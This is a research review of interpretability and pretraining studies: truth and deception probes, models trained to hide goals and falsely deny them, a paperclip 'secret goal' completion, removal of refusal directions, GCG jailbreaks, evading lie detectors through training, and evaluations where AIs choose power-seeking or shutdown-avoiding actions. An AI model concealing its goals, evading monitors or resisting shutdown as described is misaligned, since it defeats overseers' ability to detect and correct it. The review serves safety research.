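An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a θ computed from statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction found by logistic regression on the same statements classified the Spanish sentences about as well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. Surprisingly, the direction for likely text had effects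 of 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because the likely Spanish translations were nearly always the true ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a truth probe may be detecting what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements can't rule this out. A better test would use statements that are widely believed but false, such as "The well is clean" in Harker's village.

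### Truthfulness as a trait of speakers

Attention heads are the components of a model that move information between tokens. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues used labelled answers to find heads whose activity was related to telling the truth, then shifted those activations towards truth as the model wrote its answers. They applied this to LLaMA, a base model, and to Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made from it by instruction tuning. Joshi, Rando and colleagues report in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that the method made answers more truthful. This might be because the models made better use of what they knew or because they wrote in the voice of a more careful person.

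Joshi and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They suggest that truthful sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. On this account, a model can learn about truth without labels by grouping these sources into a truthful persona and predicting that a source that is right about vaccines will also be right about the climate.

Their experiments on Alpaca gave this idea some support. A probe given only Alpaca's activations on a TruthfulQA question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether Alpaca would answer it truthfully. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of unrelated questions that Alpaca answered truthfully, as judged by people, from 32% to 58%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have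 learned to deny things. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that untruthfulness generalises to other questions than that truthfulness does.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic, an experiment that is more relevant here because Alpaca isn't a base model. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version of the data, some agents were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. A network trained on this version predicted that an agent that had been right about three operators would also be right about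 the fourth. This generalisation broke down when agents were right about different operators and no group was consistently truthful.

The networks also represented both answers before outputting either. Probes could read the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Control probes for an unrelated operation scored below 50%. So a network predicting an agent that is usually wrong still computed the right answer, and then apparently selected the false one. The set-up made this easier than it would be in real text, because it named the agent and made both answers equally easy to compute.

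### Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version. They used simple true and false statements to compute a truth direction in each model. A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the post-trained model as a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, differing by less than 4 percentage points on all six data sets. In nearly every case, the base model's direction was also at least as good as the post-trained model's own direction at making the post-trained model switch between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

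The base model's refusal direction did not transfer in this way. The post-trained model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's reduced it only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when its own was added. Post-training seems to have preserved how the model represents truth while changing what makes it refuse.

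The result on truth warrants caution because Du and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE". In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, activations at that position already encoded the answer the model was about to give. The direction that Du and colleagues found may therefore partly represent which of the two words the model is about to write, and it would be unsurprising if that survived post-training.

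*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the same two models, looking at the attention heads through which somebody's wrong opinion changes the answer. The ten strongest heads in the later layers had almost the same average effect in the base model (0.118) as in the post-trained one (0.117). So the mechanism for agreeing with a falsehood was largely in place before post-training, although this is evidence about yielding to an opinion rather than planning to deceive.

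### Deception probes since 2025

Most recent work tries to detect lies told by assistants. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested several ways of training a probe. In one, a model processed scientific facts after being told to be honest or dishonest, and the probe learned to separate the two conditions. Another used short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

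von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retrained these and other probes and tested them on role play. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, answer factual questions both as an assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted any answer that contradicts the assistant's usual belief as a lie. In a harder test, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away which was which. A third test used answers in which the true one broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. The scores are AUCs, and one below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

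| What the probe was trained on | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
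| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The training data probably explain much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues report that the facts used with the honest and dishonest instructions were all true. The "dishonest" examples therefore contained no lies, and they were the ones that disobeyed the instruction, so a probe trained on them could easily learn to detect disobedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row, partly on cases where the true answer disobeys an order, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because it suggests that the model still represents the truth while playing somebody who denies it.

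But this probe doesn't detect an intention to mislead. A sincere flat-earther is like the villager who trusts Harker, and the probe is meant to flag both the villager and Harker. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten data sets with Gemma 2 9B and concluded that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. Von Klinski and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt such conclusions unless the test also separates intent from obedience.

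Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data for many probe failures. In Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, probes trained on text in several styles had AUCs of about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles. But Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a harder problem in detecting lies from models trained to hold a belief and conceal it. Across 31 open models, four lie detectors, including two activation probes, improved with model capability on lies requested by a prompt. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to conceal a belief. A judge that read these models' written reasoning was right 82% of the time (averaged over lies and honest answers), though the experimenters had chosen beliefs that showed up in that reasoning.

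In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results on seven of these models and one of their own, using about 163,000 training transcripts and more complex probes. They define their target as a statement the model believes to be false, so Harker's claim would count even if his bottle held only water. In most of the training transcripts, the text establishes the truth, as the narrator's mention of the poison does for Harker's claim. In the test, each model had a hidden goal, and the probe had to distinguish false denials of that goal from true denials of other goals. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for the worst. Comparing the probabilities that a model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

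One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When it falsely denied this goal to those customers, the probe detected 94% of the denials, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When it denied the goal to users of the free service, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, a probe can miss a dangerous character while the model is playing a different one.

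As with filters for harmful web pages, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when the target is rare. If one denial in a hundred were a lie, only about a third of this probe's alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can miss many more cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979 but caught 57% of the cases when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when set to flag 1%.

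### Can a model that writes liars help to catch them?

A model needs to know about the poison to write Harker's lie, and a probe could use that knowledge to detect the lie. In Joshi and colleagues' small networks, the right answer remained readable when the network predicted a wrong one, and von Klinski and colleagues' probe could read something similar in much larger models. For a different kind of evidence, *AgentDecept* ran transcripts from Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. GLM wasn't lying, but its activations while processing Gemini's false reports still helped to identify them as false.

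Hollinsworth and colleagues' results connect this ability to a model's own lies. For almost all the models they tested, the probes learned from activations produced by falsehoods in transcripts that other systems or people had written, yet many also detected falsehoods that the model itself generated. This is the best evidence so far that representing another speaker's lie and telling one involve some of the same representations. However, it comes from post-trained models and concerns false statements rather than the wish to mislead.

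It is less clear whether the shared representation can reduce lying. Li and colleagues' steering made answers more truthful, but making a model print "TRUE" after a true statement isn't the same as making Harker confess. Developers could also train a model against a probe, but the model might learn to evade the probe and keep lying. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that training can produce a model that evades its method of reading hidden knowledge, and recommends combining that method with other checks.

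Researchers have done less of this work on base models, partly for practical reasons. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, used instruction-tuned models because they are more likely to follow a request to judge whether a statement is true. But a base model can process stories without following any request. A researcher could give it many versions of "The well is clean", spoken by liars, by honest people who are mistaken and by liars who happen to be right, and train a probe to detect only the intention to mislead. The researcher could then apply that probe to the assistant made from the same base model, and check whether removing the direction the probe found makes the assistant lie less without making it worse at recognising lies. None of the studies above ran this experiment.

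## Pretraining experiments with more or less harmful text

The exposure reading holds that a model must learn from harmful text to recognise harm and avoid it. Some researchers have tested this by training new models on altered text and comparing them. Their results appear to conflict. Adding posts from an abusive forum made a small model easier to detoxify, but removing documents about dangerous biology made a larger one harder to misuse.

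*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2023 study in which Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic text out of pretraining data. The filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering, so developers seemed to have to choose between a more toxic model and a less able one. Li and colleagues instead asked how toxic a model remains after developers try to reduce its toxicity.

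### Entanglement in a toy model

A model usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of its directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues described this in 2022 as superposition. Li and colleagues measure how badly it affects a single concept i by finding the other concept whose direction is closest:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i

They call this the concept's entanglement. All the vectors have length 1, so entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between the concept's direction and any other.

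Low entanglement makes steering more precise. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with a direction for informal speech. Subtracting 3 units of toxicity then also removes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 units of informality, and the model may start to write more formally. If the cosine is 0.2, the same subtraction removes only 0.6 units of informality.

To find out what determines entanglement, the team trained very small transformers, networks of the same type as large language models, on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, which gave the networks twelve features to fit into four dimensions. However the networks arrange twelve directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap between any two can't be lower than

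√[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43

The team then made one source rarer than the other two and trained ten networks at each level of rarity. Features from the rare source were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as that source supplied more of the data. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8, so the networks used their space far less efficiently than they could have.

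By analogy, toxicity should be badly entangled with other features in a model trained on a cleaned corpus, and adding toxic text should reduce the entanglement. The analogy is loose, because toxicity is much vaguer than one of twelve fixed sequences, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has. Li and colleagues report probe accuracy rather than the entanglement measure for the language models in their main experiment. The two are related, but a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with another concept's.

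### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on about 20 billion tokens from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture from different random starting points. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed so that adding 4chan posts would not displace useful text.

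Models with more 4chan text therefore trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. The extra text doesn't seem to have made them much more capable. At checkpoints with equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% with a 20% share.

The "clean" corpus still contained some harmful text, as Mendu and colleagues' audit of C4 showed, so the experiment compares models trained on a little harmful text with models trained on a lot. It can't show how a model trained on none would behave.

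To test how well the models represented toxicity, the team first trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads in each model. They used 8,960 passages from ToxiGen, a machine-written data set with both harmless text and toxic statements about 13 minority groups. The probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none, but the average gain was only about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of highly accurate heads also grew, which Li and colleagues consider more important because they steer only the 30 best heads.

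The researchers steered the models using the method from *Inference-Time Intervention*. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers used the loss on ordinary web text to measure how much the steering damaged each model's general ability.

| 4chan share | Intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
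|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Prompt asking for civility | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Prompt asking for civility | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
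| 10% | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. Weak steering reduced its ToxiGen score to 16.25, with a loss of 2.65. The clean model was more toxic than this even with medium steering, scoring 28.31, and its loss was higher, at 2.72.

The advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering of the 10% model and medium steering of the clean model give nearly the same toxicity, 20.09 and 20.41, with slightly less damage to the 10% model. When both are steered one level more strongly, the results are again close, with toxicity scores of 14.28 for the 10% model and 13.33 for the clean model, and losses of 2.85 and 2.88. The probes were trained on ToxiGen passages, so the steering may suit ToxiGen better. The lowest toxicity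 score in the table, 2.63, comes with a loss of 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with about 14 for the same model without steering.

Most developers rely on post-training rather than steering, so the results for preference tuning may matter more. Li and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, to models pretrained with different shares of 4chan data. The 10% model then had a large advantage over the clean model on both tests, scoring 27.45 against 38.86 on ToxiGen and 13.02 against 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning on example responses, it had hardly any advantage on ToxiGen, scoring 37.62 against 39.27.

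Adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point. Toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%. The paper doesn't establish why. Perhaps more 4chan text keeps increasing a model's propensity for abuse after its representation of toxicity has mostly stopped improving. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment, and they don't recommend 10% as a general rule.

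They also attacked the models with GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models, so the 4chan text offered no protection by itself.

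The models are very small by current standards, and all the toxic text came from one forum. The measurements also depend on a single classifier, Perspective API, so the results cover abusive language, not harm in general. The classifier tends to overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention minorities, so a steered model might improve its ToxiGen score partly by mentioning minorities less often.

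Even so, the DPO result is good evidence that a more toxic base model can become a less toxic assistant. This supports the exposure reading's claim that harmful text is useful, but it doesn't show that such text is necessary, since something milder might work as well.

### Labels, rewriting and commentary

Developers can keep harmful text in the corpus and label it as harmful, as two groups did in 2023. Korbak and colleagues used conditional training, in which the model learns to predict text together with a label for how well it fits human preferences. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), summarising this work in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, say that the resulting models, with about 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models fine-tuned later. Prabhumoye and colleagues placed a toxicity score, or a sentence stating whether the text was toxic,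 before each training example. To get civil output, the user starts the prompt with the label for civil text.

A model trained on an unlabelled corpus learns to reproduce its mixture of civil and toxic text. If the passages are labelled as civil or toxic, the developer can use the civil label to request only civil text. Suppose 4% of the corpus is toxic, and that a passage contains an insult with probability 0.5 if it is toxic and 0.01 if it is civil. A model that reproduces the mixture writes an insult about 3% of the time. A model that has learned the labels perfectly and is prompted with the civil one does so 1% of the time, however much toxic text the corpus contains. An abusive prompt can still outweigh the label, because the label is only part of the model's evidence about the speaker.

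Li and colleagues compared both of Prabhumoye's methods with their own. On ToxiGen, the method using numerical scores reduced the clean model's toxicity from 41.40 to 22.02, and the method using sentences reduced it to 18.99. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity fell only from 31.15 to 28.32 with numerical scores and to 30.09 with sentences.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the paper that proposed a report card for corpora, Maini and colleagues did more than label harmful text. They had a language model rewrite harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. They turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which someone asks for help with a harmful act and is refused. They also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model being trained learned to predict the tag wherever the content was harmful. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses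 these predictions during text generation. It keeps ten possible continuations and discards the half in which the tag seems most likely to come next.

According to Sam and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, these changes made models much more robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data, which often weakens refusals. The 2025 models had the changes from the start of pretraining, and Sam and colleagues wanted to know whether a later start would work better. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One had the rewritten and tagged data from the start. Two others got it after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained only on safe text, as if a developer had filtered out everything harmful.

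With ordinary sampling, the safe-only base model was the least safe of the four when given the beginning of a harmful request. The models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and they also did well after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, the model that switched at 20% did best. SafeBeam worked best when the changes were included from the start, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Against the GCG attack, however, SafeBeam worked best in the models that switched at 20% or 60%.

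Probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models trained on the new data from the start, especially when the data included tags. Yet those models weren't the safest under ordinary sampling, so a clearer representation of harm didn't guarantee better behaviour. It did help when SafeBeam used the model's predictions about harm to choose the output.

The poor result for the safe-only model is not clear evidence against filtering. Its training data lacked the refusals and explanations as well as the harmful material, and either omission could have made it less safe. Models that switched to the new data earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that safety didn't steadily improve as the amount increased. Since the new data consisted largely of rewritten passages and refusals, the study suggests that text explaining harm can provide much of the benefit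 that the exposure reading attributes to harmful text itself.

Synthetic persona pretraining keeps the original harmful text but adds moral commentary. In a preliminary 2026 experiment, its developers appended short reflections to 10% of the documents in a 100-billion-token corpus so that the model would learn the character of a good assistant from them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus from the start, then fine-tuned in the same way as the comparison models, gave in to an average of 1.7% of attacks across five tests. This rate was 63% lower than that of a model trained without the reflections.

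However, a 63% reduction means that the comparison model gave in only about 4.6% of the time, so there was little room to improve. The developers acknowledge that some confidence intervals overlap and that models already do very well on these tests. Filtering out about 5% of the corpus had no clear benefit, but the filter was a small classifier that may have missed much of the text it was meant to remove. The developers released a full paper with larger models in August 2026, and these early figures are best read as a reason to run those larger tests.

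### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted developers to be able to release a model's parameters without releasing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo existing protections. The team expected that facts the model had never learned would be much harder to bring out.

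Their filter started with a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 biology documents. The stricter version removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those classified as harmless. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

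To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers used questions about related but harmless biology. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models performed at about chance level on the second version and weren't noticeably worse in unrelated subjects.

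The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only in post-training. Circuit breaking, one of those post-training methods, disrupts a model's activations when it processes dangerous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that protection but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

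But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered well when it included the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the filtered corpus. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps by teaching them enough vocabulary to guess better.

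Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed words and phrases rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. A classifier decided which tokens were medical. In one version of the method, the model still read those tokens but didn't learn to predict them, so the training loss became

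L = −Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the other version, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

When they used replacement, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences barely changed, though their knowledge of biology declined slightly.

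According to the exposure reading, a model that knows no medicine should struggle to recognise a medical question. Rathi and Radford tested this by training chat versions of their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

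They suggest that the token-filtered model only had to detect words in a question that it hadn't been trained on. This shortcut wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in civil text. It also has limits within medicine. Probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but they had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model may be able to refuse every question about viruses, but it would probably be poor at distinguishing a question about vaccines from one about weapons.

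### Knowledge and propensity

One proposed way to reconcile these results is that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general propensities. To see why this might be so, let q be the probability that a model tries to carry out a harmful request and s the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The rate of harm is then

R = q × s

Suppose that for requests about a pathogen, q is 0.5 and s is 0.6, so R is 0.30. If filtering reduces s to 0.01, R falls to 0.005. If post-training instead reduces q to 0.01, R falls to 0.006, which is almost as low. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model to comply with everything sets q to 1. The attacker then succeeds 1% of the time with the filtered model and 60% of the time with the post-trained model.

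Filtering can't do the same for insults. Any fluent model can write one, so s is close to 1, and filtering can only affect q. Harker's crime involves both kinds of ability. A filter could remove most of a model's knowledge of poisons, but it couldn't remove the ability to lie about the well, because a model that can write "The well is clean" when that is true can also write it when the well is poisoned.

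The experiments on biology and medicine support the claim about knowledge. The effects were large, and two teams found them with different methods. However, the experiments used fairly small models and substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

Filtering does change propensities, so the claim about them is too strong. Before any intervention, Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than the one with 10% 4chan, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues had also made GPT-2 less toxic by training it further on non-toxic documents. The clean model lost its advantage after steering or DPO. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that filtering out toxic text lowers a base model's propensity for toxicity but can make later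 training less effective at lowering it further.

Even the narrower claim depends mainly on one set of experiments with billion-parameter models. The safe-only model in the timing study provides weaker support because it also lacked refusals. Rathi and Radford tested only medical knowledge, but they expect their results to extend to character traits and other propensities. Some of these propensities concern stories about misaligned AI, which could affect how a model expects an AI assistant to behave.

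Knowledge and propensity are also harder to separate in practice. Fraud, for example, requires facts about banking, a willingness to deceive and some skill at sounding sincere. A better test would use several copies of one corpus. Researchers would remove technical instructions for fraud from one copy and the words of fraudsters from another, while keeping news reports and court judgments in both. They would then train a model on each copy, apply the same post-training to all of them, and test each model's knowledge of fraud, its ability to recognise fraud and whether it complies with requests for help. If the model trained without the fraudsters' words recognised fraud as well as the others, that would be evidence against the exposure reading.

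An assistant that can search the web can look up what the filter removed. In the equation, web search raises s again, so safety depends once more on q. The *Deep Ignorance* results with abstracts in the prompt show that this can happen in practice. Filtering can make a stolen or downloaded model less useful to an attacker, but an assistant with access to documents also has to be unwilling to misuse them.

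### What developers do

O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, and it plans to add filters for individual harms. For Beam, it relied mostly on post-training. It trained a separate copy of the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, then used that copy as a teacher for the final model. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

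These rates describe Beam as released. Anyone can download and fine-tune it, and O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter for that situation. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company that keeps its parameters private could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company wouldn't need to train the second model from scratch, because their experiments indicate that it could add the missing knowledge to the filtered model fairly efficiently, though at a cost that would still deter most attackers.

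## Pretraining experiments with text about AI systems

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of writing about artificial intelligence, much of it describing machines that lie to people or resist shutdown. Some of this is fiction, such as the scenes with HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and some is safety research that describes the same behaviour in order to prevent it. A base model continuing a dialogue as an AI assistant may draw on all of this when predicting what the assistant will do. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in a March 2025 essay as self-fulfilling misalignment, in which predictions of AI misbehaviour could help to bring it about. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

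Training on descriptions of an AI can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no examples to copy. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. Answering in German is a much simpler behaviour than seeking power, so the result may not extend to power-seeking.

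Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and then gave the user a harmless answer. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a common example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would encourage this particular goal, and they are probably right that the model took it from such writing. But the experimenters had already written that the model had a secret goal, and it only had to name one, so the completion shows what the model associates with scheming AIs and is hardly evidence that Claude has a secret goal.

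A model could learn about self-preservation from text about people, even if its corpus contained no text about AI. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. One passage was about HAL 9000, but another described a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake.

### Changing what the corpus says about AI

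Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different text about AI. They wanted to measure the "alignment prior", their term for how likely a base model is to behave in aligned or misaligned ways when a prompt gives it a certain persona. In their main tests, the persona was an AI.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The team compared four conditions:

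- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AIs choose misaligned actions.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AIs choose aligned actions, often after considering the alternative.

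The synthetic documents, which included research papers, news articles and science fiction, made up about 1% of the training data.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI to gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current AI's values. The models answered with a single letter, and the team averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

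Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. The team based the synthetic documents on these, writing about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the training data.

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received only about 500 million tokens of the synthetic text. Some received it during midtraining, and others during an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, and its last column shows results without a system prompt.

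| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained model, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
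| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned examples at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding aligned examples had a far larger effect than removing text about AI systems, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Misaligned examples spread throughout training made little difference to the base model, and none on the textbook questions. The same kind of text had a strong effect when it was added late in training, even though those models saw only about a tenth as much of it. Developers can therefore add aligned examples to an existing base model.

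The drop from 45% to 9% is less dramatic for an attacker, because it divides the odds of a misaligned choice by only about eight. If the Bayesian account of prompting is roughly right, an attacker could more than cancel the benefit by adding two sentences to the prompt that each triple those odds. The documents made the model less likely to choose misaligned actions, but there is no reason to think they removed its capacity to do so.

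After post-training, the models given aligned examples scored lower on general ability than the unfiltered model. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 47% for the two models that got aligned examples late and 45% for the model that got them throughout. The drop was larger on some tests. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the model with aligned examples throughout scored 55%, compared with 66% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues consider the overall drop minimal. They trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, so they can't tell how much of the drop is due to chance. The model with misaligned examples throughout also scored lower than the unfiltered model, at 46%, so the aligned content of the documents may not be the cause.

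### What survived post-training

The team post-trained all the models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with preference tuning. This narrowed the differences between the models but didn't remove them. When a system prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned examples throughout.

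Without that prompt, post-training made the aligned model slightly worse, raising its rate from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which were about deception and power-seeking by AIs, and the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about users asking for something dangerous or toxic.

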